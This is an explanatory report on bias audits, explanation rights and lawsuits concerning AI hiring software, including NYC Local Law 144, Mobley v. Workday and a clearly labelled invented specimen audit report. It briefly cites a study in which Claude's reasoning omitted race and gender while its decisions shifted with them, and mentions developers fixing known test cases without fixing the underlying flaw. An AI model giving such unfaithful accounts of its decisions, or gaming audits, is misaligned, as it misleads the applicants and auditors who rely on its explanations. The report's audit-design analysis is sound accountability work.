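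The AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a listed high-risk system is used in a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers hiring and emergency triage but not the separate category of regulated products, so a patient whose scan went through an AI-based medical device may have no right to an explanation under the Act. Since the delay also postpones the rules that define high-risk systems, the right is unlikely to help many people before December 2027.

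Europeans already have a narrower right under general data protection law. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile-phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that a company could describe how different data would have changed the result, which an auditor can find out by changing a file and running it through the system again.

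### Human review

Colorado's definition of meaningful human review is stricter than most. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence and not default to the software's output. The reviewer must also be able to learn the principal factors behind that output, though the act doesn't require the notice given to the applicant to list them. A person gets this review only if they ask for it, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so an employer with 50,000 rejected applicants might argue that it cannot review them all.

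California uses human involvement mainly to decide whether its privacy rules apply. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employer that wants to avoid the rules therefore has a reason to document what its reviewers do.

The AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and deployers to assign oversight to competent staff with the necessary authority. The staff must be able to ignore or reverse an output, and to stay aware that they may rely on it too much. These conditions are sensible, but participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment were also free to ignore the advice, and most copied it. None of the three rules requires a deployer to report how often reviewers override the software for each group.

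### Whether explanations can replace group statistics

There are good reasons to rely on individual explanations. They don't require an employer to record anyone's race or tempt it to adjust results by race, which is what worries the Office of Legal Counsel. They also help people harmed by errors that don't show up in group statistics. If software misreads an applicant's dates, an impact ratio of 0.97 doesn't help her, but an explanation could lead her to the mistake within a month.

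But a true explanation can conceal discrimination. The trucking company that rejected women because of an unjustified test could have truthfully told each of them that she had failed it. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men take the test, and 400 women and 700 men pass. The company sends accurate rejection letters to 600 women and 300 men. Applicants can't tell from these letters that the impact ratio is 0.57, and they have no reason to ask whether the test measures what the job needs.

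A false explanation is worse, because a rejected applicant could not detect it from her own letter. In the study by Karvonen and Marks, Claude's reasoning never acknowledged race or gender, even where its decision changed with the applicant's identity. Only a comparison across cases would reveal that omission.

Statistics have the opposite weakness, because they can't show a particular person why she was rejected. A law that requires only one kind of evidence therefore leaves some people with no way to prove their complaints. A regulator could combine the two by counting the reasons in rejection letters separately for women and men. Employers would then have to keep the reasons together with data on sex and race. Colorado's act does not explicitly require them to keep demographic data, but the federal record-keeping rule does, so its repeal might matter more to auditors than the loss of the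 guidelines' advice on validation.

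## What happened when audits and lawsuits tested hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is the main test so far of mandatory, published bias audits in hiring. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues found audits from only 31 organisations in the law's first 16 months. Rejected applicants have also sued, which lets them demand records that published audits don't contain. The best-known case, *Mobley v. Workday*, began in 2023, and the court has not yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

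### What the New York law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that gives applicants a score, category, ranking or recommendation, if that output substantially assists or replaces the employer's judgment. Under the law's rules, the output meets this test only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters give a score and work experience equal weight therefore needs no audit, even though a score can sway people who think they are ignoring it. The law also protects only people who have applied for a specific job, so it does not cover software that searches a database for people to contact.

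The auditor calculates impact ratios from each group's selection rate or, for a tool that scores applicants, from the share of each group that scores above the median. The comparisons cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not age or disability.

Comparing the shares of each group that score above the median can hide a disparity among the top scorers, who are usually the people employers interview. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped score distributions with the same spread, but group B's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. About 54 percent of group A and 46 percent of group B score above the overall median, a ratio of 0.85. An employer that interviews only the top 5 percent would select about 6 percent of group A and 4 percent of group B, a ratio of about 0.66.

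The auditor must not have built, sold or used the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The audit must normally use records of real applicants, but can use test data if there are too few. An employer can rely on an audit that pools several employers' data if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Each employer must post the ratios, the number of people behind them, the number whose sex or race is unknown, and the date it began using the tool. It must also notify applicants who live in the city ten business days before using the tool. Applicants may ask for another selection process, but the employer can refuse.

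The law does not set a passing score for audits. In one of the city's examples of a compliant audit, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". Three of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, so the women's impact ratio is 0.33. The groups are tiny, but the employer could post that ratio and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

An employer that uses a tool without an audit can be fined up to $500 for the first day and $500 to $1,500 for each later day, or at most $44,000 over 30 days. Posting a low ratio brings no fine, but it could give applicants evidence for a discrimination claim under another law. A large employer with worrying results might therefore prefer to risk the fine.

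### What the published audits contained

According to Gerchick and colleagues, an early search by Wright and colleagues in *Null Compliance* (2024) found only 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Wright and colleagues could not tell how many employers were breaking the law, because an employer with no audit might have ignored its duty or decided that the law did not cover its tool. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* traces part of the problem to how the law was drafted. The original proposal aimed to cover most automated hiring tools, but the final version covers only those that substantially assist or replace human decisions.

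Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. Only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies, had posted one. The researchers had to save their own copies because some organisations replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. Of the 25 reports they found from 2023, only 13 were followed by another in 2024.

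Three-quarters of the reports used real applicants' records, 16 percent used test data, and the researchers could not identify the source for the rest. Two audits could not show how the tools treat real people, because one relied on scores from a random-number function and the other used test data that gave every group the same selection rate.

Pooling data from several employers was a problem even when audits used real records. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the hiring-software company HireVue, and these audits appear to include results from the same analyses. Readers often could not tell how much of an audit's data, if any, came from the employer that posted it.

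In 83 percent of the audits, the tool had assessed some people whose sex or race was unknown. To find out how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest possible selection rate for each group:

lowest rate = selected ÷ (assessed + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (assessed + unknown)

In another of the city's sample audits, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.84. That ratio leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51, if the tool rejected them all, to 1.27, if it selected them all.

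Under this extreme assumption, 70 percent of the ratios in the published audits could be below 0.8. The share falls to 28 percent if the unknown applicants have the same demographic mix as the others. The second figure is more realistic, but it still means the audits could miss many disparities.

Even without this adjustment, 53 percent of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found that 96 percent of ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because Wright's reports contained about 30 ratios on average. If 4 percent of ratios fall below 0.8 independently of one another, about 70 percent of reports that long will contain at least one. One low ratio in a long table is therefore weak evidence of bias, especially when the group is small. None of the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by sex alone.

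An applicant who found an employer's audit could see how the tool had treated broad groups in some pool of applicants, but she could rarely connect those figures to her own rejection. The researchers could not identify the job the tool was used for in 62 percent of audits. In 86 percent, they could not find the date the tool was first used, which the law requires employers to post.

### How the city enforced the law

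In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers are complying.

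The department had checked 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including possible problems with the data and the auditors' independence. These violations were not established, but the gap suggests that the department's checks were superficial. The 32 companies came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union publications that listed employers with posted audits, so checking them could not reveal employers that had failed to post a required audit.

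The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to research why it receives so few complaints, or to create a process for finding unreported violations. It also declined to investigate all the potential violations fully, though it may review some. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, report that the department cited limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is a weak reason, because the department has mostly relied on complaints, and most of the test complaints never reached it.

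### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's hiring software, and was rejected every time. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Discrimination law mainly regulates employers, so his case depends on treating Workday as its customers' agent, meaning a company that does part of their hiring.

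In July 2024 the court let that theory proceed because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegate traditional hiring functions to Workday's software, including rejecting applicants, and that the software does more than apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). The court did not decide whether the allegations were true, only that they could make Workday liable if proved.

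On 16 May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over, who could then join the age claim as a "collective". Workday argued that it does not recommend applicants, but Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match feature, which rates how well an applicant's skills fit a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday also argued that employers use its features differently. Lin answered that everyone in the group shares one central question, whether the software disadvantages older applicants. The standard at this stage was low, and the ruling's only direct effect was to let Mobley's notice go out.

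The shared question may be harder to answer if the software's effects vary between jobs, as they did with pymetrics. Mobley's complaint alleges that one Workday tool incorporates pymetrics. Workday told the court, without submitting evidence, that the tool only connects employers to other companies' AI. In July 2025 Lin also included features from HiredScore, which Workday had acquired. PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit* reports that she left differences between the scoring methods for a later stage.

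A ruling on 22 June 2026 strengthened the agency theory under California law. Workday had argued that it could be liable only if its customers were. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Judge Lin rejected this argument because a 2023 California Supreme Court decision makes an agent directly liable for its own part in hiring. When several companies share a decision, applicants may therefore not have to prove a case against each employer before holding the vendor responsible.

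The same ruling let one plaintiff argue that the software could screen people out because of signs of illness, such as medical leave. HR Dive reports that her claim concerns asthma and cancer survivorship. A New York audit would not test for this because it does not cover disability. Lin rejected other additions to the complaint, including a theory based on Workday's use of the tools to hire its own staff, because she had not given permission to add them. She did not decide whether the claims she allowed were true.

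### What discovery reveals

A lawsuit can produce more detail than a published audit because each side must hand over relevant evidence during discovery. Workday gave the plaintiffs a list of its customers in October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday's later filings divide the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations into 112 that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. An applicant cannot learn from a pooled audit whether a particular employer had switched the feature on, which determines whether it could have affected her application.

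The plaintiffs also asked for Workday's own bias tests and its customers' applicant data. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, refused both requests. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that attorney-client privilege protected the test data because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". A vendor can therefore advertise that it tests for bias and still withhold the results from people who allege bias.

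Law firms describe the limits of this ruling differently. Houston Harbaugh says that privilege covered the tests' data, code and results. *Behind the Privilege Shield* (Silva Blanco, Medeiros and Ross, 2026) says that Workday had to produce the historical data behind its audits, and that privilege does not extend to raw facts or reports submitted to regulators. Both could be right if the lawyers selected a privileged test set from ordinary records that remain available.

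Beeler refused to order Workday to release its customers' applicant data. Workday's contract makes each employer the owner of its data, so the court found that Workday lacked the necessary control (CDF Labor Law, 2026). But some employers that received subpoenas had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday, and Beeler encouraged the parties to resolve this together. She did order Workday to produce reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because it uses the same tools and the reports could show what it knew about possible disparities.

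In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to proceed as a class action (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday argues that for most of them, there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their applications. It also says that the data produced in discovery do not include age, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse it, and that the expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

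Workday's point about the missing age data is serious. Everyone in the collective is 40 or over, so even complete records of their applications would not show whether younger applicants did better. Workday also argues, less convincingly, that plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from those that had not. People who join a lawsuit over rejections will naturally report many of them from both kinds of employer. A better test would compare older and younger applicants' selection rates at each kind of employer.

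### Kistler v. Eightfold

Kistler and Bhaumik's claim against Eightfold does not require group statistics. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) explains that they want the court to treat Eightfold's "Match Score" as a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. They argue that Eightfold collects information about applicants, evaluates it and sells the result to employers, much as a background-check company does. If the court agreed, the act's rules on notice, consent and correction would apply.

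The case has since moved from state to federal court. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges Eightfold takes data from online sources, including social media profiles. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports a further allegation that the software gives people labels such as "team player" or "introvert" before any person reads their applications.

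In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex, it argues that the act does not apply to software that analyses information applicants provide for an employer's internal use. Much may therefore depend on where the data came from. Eightfold looks more like a supplier of office software if it processes only what applicants submit to an employer, and more like a background-check company if it adds information from elsewhere.

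If the plaintiffs win, applicants could find and correct errors in the information behind their scores, but the ruling would not establish whether those scores were biased.

### Speed, cost, coverage and evidence

| | Published audits in New York | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A new audit every year | *Mobley* began in 2023; the hearing on whether it can proceed as a class action is in March 2027 |
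| Cost | Applicants can read them for free | Years of work for lawyers on both sides |
| Coverage | Sex and race, at employers that consider themselves covered | Also age and disability, across the country, but only at companies that somebody sues |
| Evidence | Pooled rates and impact ratios | Customers' settings and internal documents, unless privileged |

The plaintiffs' lawyers caused some of the delay in *Mobley*. The request for Workday's audit documents was already before the court in May 2025, but the lawyers never filed the further arguments Beeler asked for. In the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Lin wrote that Workday's evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had the customer list but had sent no subpoenas to employers. She questioned whether they would commit the resources the case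 needed.

The work would be expensive even for diligent lawyers, because the applicant data belong to hundreds of separate employers. A city agency could ask for the same information without first persuading a judge that millions of applicants belong in one case. New York's department can look for violations without waiting for complaints, but it has rarely done so.

An audit can produce group statistics quickly, and a lawsuit can show whether an employer used the feature in question, but neither can measure an age disparity if nobody recorded the applicants' ages. The New York law does not require a comparison by age, and Workday now cites the missing data as a reason to break up the age-discrimination collective.

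## What an audit report needs to contain, and what access it takes

A regulator needs figures that it can check and compare across companies, and the name of whoever is accountable for them. BABL AI's 2025 audit of Eightfold's model, for example, contains figures that don't agree. It lists 62.4 percent of women and 59.9 percent of men as scoring above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 0.96, but it prints the ratio as 0.932. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) uses data from the same audit and gives the women's rate as 64.2 percent. That fits a ratio of 0.933, so the 62.4 may be a typing error. Either ratio is well above 0.8, but a regulator could tell which figure is wrong if BABL AI had also printed how many women and men scored above the median.

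An audit report needs to give the developer failures that its engineers can reproduce, with the exact input, model version, prompt and settings for each. Engineers who have only an impact ratio of 0.71 don't know where to look, but a saved application that repeatedly scores 74 under one name and 61 under another gives them a place to start and a way to test a repair.

An employer needs audit results for its own jobs, criteria and cutoff. Employers can calibrate Eightfold's model to a job's requirements, which can change the scores, but the 2025 audit tested the model without any specific calibration. Employers can get an audit closer to their own practice. For example, Eightfold's document library lists a separate bias audit of Morgan Stanley's use of the model.

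A rejected applicant needs a reason for her own result and a way to contest it, so she should get a separate letter with her score, the cutoff, the criteria that lowered her score, and contact details for someone who can change the decision.

### A specimen report

The page below is for an invented retailer, Halden Stores, which uses an invented résumé screener called RankRight. It compares only Black and white applicants to keep the example short.

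| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and prompt | Invented: RankRight 3.2, built on general model G (version of 12 February 2026), with prompt 14. The auditor holds a copy of the prompt and settings. |
| Decision tested | Invented: whether a recruiter sees the application, which requires a score of at least 70 out of 100. |
| Groups, counts and missing data | Invented: 2,790 white and 1,624 Black applicants, March to August 2026. Race unknown for another 2,100. |
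| Store supervisor | Invented: 540 of 1,200 white applicants passed (45%) and 192 of 600 Black applicants (32%). Ratio 0.71, 95% interval 0.62 to 0.81. |
| Warehouse associate | Invented: 900 of 1,500 white applicants passed (60%) and 610 of 1,000 Black applicants (61%). Ratio 0.98, interval 0.92 to 1.05. |
| Data analyst | Invented: 36 of 90 white applicants passed (40%) and 7 of 24 Black applicants (29%). Ratio 0.73, interval 0.37 to 1.43. Unresolved. |
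| Smallest gap the data could reliably reveal | Invented: about 7 percentage points for supervisors and more than 30 for analysts. |
| Test formats | Invented: 500 supervisor applications, ten runs under each of two names, recording scores and pass/fail results. Changing the name moved the pass rate by 0.4 points (interval −0.8 to 1.6). As a control, removing a required qualification lowered 96% of scores. |
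| Likely cause | Invented: Halden's criterion "no gaps in employment". Without it, 560 white and 246 Black supervisor applicants pass, a ratio of 0.88. |
| Owner of the fix | Invented: Halden's head of recruitment must drop the criterion or show by 30 November 2026 that it predicts performance. RankRight's product manager must remove it from the default template. |
| Retest | Invented: by 1 October 2027, and before any change to the model, prompt, criteria or cutoff. |
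| Auditor | Invented: fixed fee from Halden. The auditor chose the positions and may publish without approval. |
| Challenges | Invented: a named recruitment manager replies within 14 days and can order a new review. |

Pooling the three jobs would give a ratio of 0.94 and hide the problem with supervisors. Because the page lists counts, a regulator can recalculate every ratio.

The auditor tested the likely cause given in the report by removing the criterion and rescoring the same applications. The improvement to 0.88 may still be overstated. If an auditor tries many criteria and reports the one that narrows the gap most, part of the improvement will be due to chance, so Halden should check the result on new applications. The test also can't show whether the criterion is justified, so Halden has to produce evidence about job performance.

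A rejected supervisor applicant could learn from her letter that she scored 64, and that she scored above 70 in most of 20 repeated runs without the employment-gap criterion. She could then dispute the gap or ask why it matters for the job.

### What each level of access can answer

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and read outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's internal workings, and outside-the-box access covers information about how a company built and deployed the system. A bias audit also needs records of what happened to real people, which the table lists separately.

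| Access | Question the auditor can answer | Question that stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Does the result change when only the name changes? | Whom did the employer actually reject? |
| Logs and outcomes | Who was affected, in which decision and by how much? | Did identity cause the difference? |
| Weights | Does a representation of race inside the model influence its output? | What did recruiters do with the score? |
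| Documentation | Which design choice might explain the problem, and who made it? | Does the system behave as its documents describe? |

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than access to a system's outputs. With outputs alone, an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the findings depend on which ones the auditor thinks to try. The auditor also can't examine a product's parts separately, such as a model and the filter that screens its answers. A developer that knows the test cases can correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

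Access to a model's internals can sometimes help an auditor show that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to users' politics. If a classifier cannot predict from the model's internal representations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against pandering than many even-handed answers would be. A hiring model would rarely pass the equivalent test, because models readily infer race and sex from résumés. The auditor would still have to find out whether the model uses what it infers.

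*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks than stronger access, and shows how the system actually behaves. The last advantage holds only if the auditor tests the configuration the employer uses.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, and the right level of access depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. Many of the failures that worry Casper and colleagues are rare and hard to trigger, such as a strange prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. A résumé screener, however, makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, so an auditor with its outputs and outcome records can measure a disparity well without the model's weights. The weights become useful when the auditor has found a disparity and can't explain it by changing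 the résumés.

Accurate documentation can also give a misleading impression of the results. Bommasani and colleagues mention an earlier study, funded by pymetrics, in which outside researchers inspected seven of the company's models and found that it had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Records of real applications later showed adverse impact in dozens of positions. Both findings can be true, because after a model passes a check during training, employers may use it on different applicants.

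### Security, trade secrets and privacy

Developers object that deeper access could leak their models or trade secrets, and that a stolen model could be misused. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would "always be better methods" than source code access for verifying performance, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

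Casper and colleagues propose several ways to give auditors access without handing over the model. An auditor could develop analyses on a mock version of the model and data, then send them to run on the developer's servers. Auditors could also work on site, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Financial auditors already handle secrets under confidentiality clauses and conflict-of-interest rules. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be more likely to leak secrets than auditors, since competitors regularly try to recruit them.

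These answers are good but incomplete. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to make remote access both flexible and secure, because an auditor could reconstruct a model's weights from some of the quantities a legitimate analysis might request. They suggest letting developers challenge particular requests before an adjudicator. Another obstacle, in hiring, is that a vendor that builds on another company's closed model has no weights to share.

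The privacy objection is stronger for applicants' records than for the model. Pymetrics could replace names with codes and share scores from games. A résumé is harder to anonymise, because a list of employers and dates can identify someone without a name. The auditor could address this by working on the vendor's or employer's computers and taking away only group totals and test results. A regulator should still be able to inspect the underlying records, or it would have to trust the totals.

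### Who pays, who chooses the scope and who may publish

Access is of limited value if the company under audit controls the question or the results. Three studies of hiring software illustrate different arrangements.

| | Eightfold's benchmark (2025) | BABL AI's audit of Eightfold (2025) | The pymetrics study (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Eightfold employs all four authors | Eightfold pays a fee that doesn't depend on the verdict | Funders include the US National Science Foundation |
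| Scope | Chosen by Eightfold's staff | BABL AI's criteria, based on the New York law | Chosen by university researchers, within an agreed research programme |
| Testing | Eightfold's staff | Eightfold's staff, with checks by BABL AI | The researchers, on data from pymetrics |
| Publication | Eightfold's staff | Employers that rely on the audit must post a summary | The researchers, after a 30-day company review |

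In the benchmark, Anzenberg and colleagues compared Eightfold's Match Score with nine general language models on roughly 10,000 real candidate-job pairs. They removed personal details from the résumés and counted a candidate as successful if the employer invited them to an on-site interview, made them an offer or hired them. Match Score predicted success better, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.77 for the best language model. Its lowest impact ratio by race was 0.957, compared with 0.809 or less for the language models. Anzenberg and colleagues conclude that their product shows accuracy and fairness are compatible.

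Both comparisons may favour Match Score. The data come from Eightfold's own customers, so recruiters may have interviewed some candidates because Match Score ranked them highly. If so, some of its apparent success at predicting recruiters' decisions came from its influence on them.

In the fairness figures, Match Score's rates probably come from the full data, and the language models' from a random sample of 10,000. Match Score's rates for all seven racial groups are within 0.1 percentage points of those in BABL AI's audit, which covered more than 16 million applications with known race. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 34 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander candidates, and their rate could easily be 16 points off by chance. The lowest ratio among several small groups tends to be low even without bias, which puts the language models at a disadvantage. But chance can't easily explain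 Llama 4-Maverick's ratio of 0.705 for Hispanic candidates, who are a much larger group.

The BABL AI audit adds an outside check, but it reviewed only tests that Eightfold ran, and the law it was done under covers only sex and race. A fee that doesn't depend on the verdict removes one incentive to be lenient, but an auditor may still be lenient in order to be hired again. Casper and colleagues warn of "opinion-shopping", in which companies choose auditors who ask for less. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning the auditors.

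The data agreement behind the pymetrics study gave the researchers much more freedom. They had to show pymetrics each paper 30 days before publication, but the company could demand only the removal of its confidential information, or a further delay of up to 30 days to file a patent. If the findings were negative, pymetrics could start fixing the problem and have its efforts described in the paper. The researchers could not try to identify applicants, and they had to encrypt the data, log who used them, and delete everything within 24 hours of the agreement's end.

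That arrangement still depended on the company's goodwill. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice. The researchers could not share the data, so other scientists can't repeat the analysis. Bommasani and colleagues fear that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data. They want legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the EU already does with very large online platforms. In Stanford's *AI hiring tools show racial bias*, Bommasani says that without such a policy, more research of this kind is "incredibly unlikely".

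A company that controls publication can also choose which tests the public sees. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* summarises tests completed in March 2026, and two months later a court allowed the company to withhold other bias tests as privileged. An audit contract should therefore allow the auditor to publish the results, including unfavourable ones.

An auditor can work with the developer and still be independent. Casper and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying it could have helped outside evaluators find more concerning behaviour in its models if it had known more about their approach. A vendor's engineers can help set up the product correctly, as long as the auditor chooses the test files and doesn't reveal which ones.

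### Audits inside the company

Outside auditors usually arrive after a product is in use. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, describe an internal audit that takes place before launch, when a company can still change or abandon the product. It has five stages:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors review the intended use and who could be harmed.
2. **Mapping.** They record who built each part, interview the staff and begin a list of possible failures.
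3. **Collecting documents.** They gather descriptions of the data and model, and note what is missing.
4. **Testing.** They try to provoke the failures on the list and rate each by likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's stated principles and agree a plan of repairs with the engineers.

Raji and colleagues apply the process to two invented products. A photo booth that detects smiles works less well for some groups, so the company can retrain it on more varied faces and leave the feature off by default. A tool that screens families for child abuse could separate a family or miss a child in danger, and the audit might lead the company to cancel it.

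The auditors keep the documents in a design history file, an idea borrowed from the medical device industry, so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions. For a résumé screener, this file could show who added an employment-gap criterion to the default template and whether anyone tested it. An outside auditor could rarely learn this from the screener's outputs.

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit. These auditors can find problems early, but a regulator or applicant has little reason to believe them when they say no problems remain. The file they compile may be their most valuable contribution to accountability, if outside auditors can read it.

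### Divided responsibility

The developer of a general model controls its training and decides when to replace it. The vendor chooses the model, writes the prompt and sets the defaults. The employer sets the criteria and cutoff and decides what recruiters do with the scores. Eightfold points out that a reviewer can view candidates in any order and ignore the model's output. That is a fair reason to hold employers responsible for how they use the scores, but it doesn't excuse a vendor whose scores are biased, because even a vendor that can't retrain the model can change the prompt or switch models.

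A single score can depend on several parts of a system, as in Eightfold's AI Interviewer. According to a June 2026 audit by BABL AI, a language model writes questions from the job description and résumé, and speech software asks them and transcribes the answers. A second language model scores the transcript against criteria that people can edit. Hiring managers see only the average score.

If one group scores lower, an auditor can look for the cause by replacing one part of the system at a time. For example, the auditor could have people transcribe the same interviews and give those transcripts to the scoring model. If the gap disappears, the vendor has to fix the transcription. If the gap appears only with one employer's edited criteria, that employer has to justify or change them.

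The June audit could not have found a transcription problem that affected some racial groups more than others. Eightfold had too little data on race, so it had a language model play candidates whose race was signalled only by a name, which doesn't reproduce an accent. The lowest ratio by race was 0.963, but with 238 synthetic interviews per group, the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 12 percentage points or more, assuming the interviews were independent. BABL AI still awarded a pass, while drawing "special attention" to the use of synthetic data.

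### When an update voids the audit

An audit describes the version that the auditor tested. Casper and colleagues use the term "black cloud" for a system whose parts keep changing, which is even harder to evaluate than a black box. Eightfold's *AI Interviewer, audited for bias. Published in full* (2026) dates its latest testing to May 2026 but doesn't name the language models or their versions, so an employer reading it in December can't tell whether its candidates face the same system.

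The Eightfold benchmark shows how much changing the model can affect impact ratios. Anzenberg and colleagues gave older and newer OpenAI models the same prompt and résumés. The table lists the lowest impact ratio for each comparison.

| Change of model | AUC | By sex | By race | By race and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 | 0.76 to 0.77 | 0.997 to 0.873 | 0.774 to 0.718 | 0.773 to 0.603 |
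| o3-mini to o4-mini | 0.76 to 0.76 | 0.938 to 0.881 | 0.640 to 0.786 | 0.647 to 0.714 |

An employer that monitored only accuracy would have noticed almost no change. Some of the change in the ratios by race may be due to chance, because the lowest ratio can come from a very small group. The comparison by sex involves far more people, so the fall from 0.997 to 0.873 is harder to attribute to chance.

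A vendor knows when it switches from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, but if the developer changes a model without changing its name, the vendor and the employer may not find out. An audit from the previous month may then no longer apply. Contracts should therefore require a fixed model version, notice before any change, and enough time to test the new version while the old one still runs. The vendor should also record the model version with every score.

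A retest can be much smaller than the original audit. Halden could save its 1,800 supervisor applications and run each one ten times after an update. Anzenberg and colleagues estimated that GPT-4.1 costs about $10 per 1,000 assessments, so this would cost about $180. If the model's developer won't promise a fixed version, Halden could run a smaller sample every week and investigate any shift larger than the normal variation between runs.
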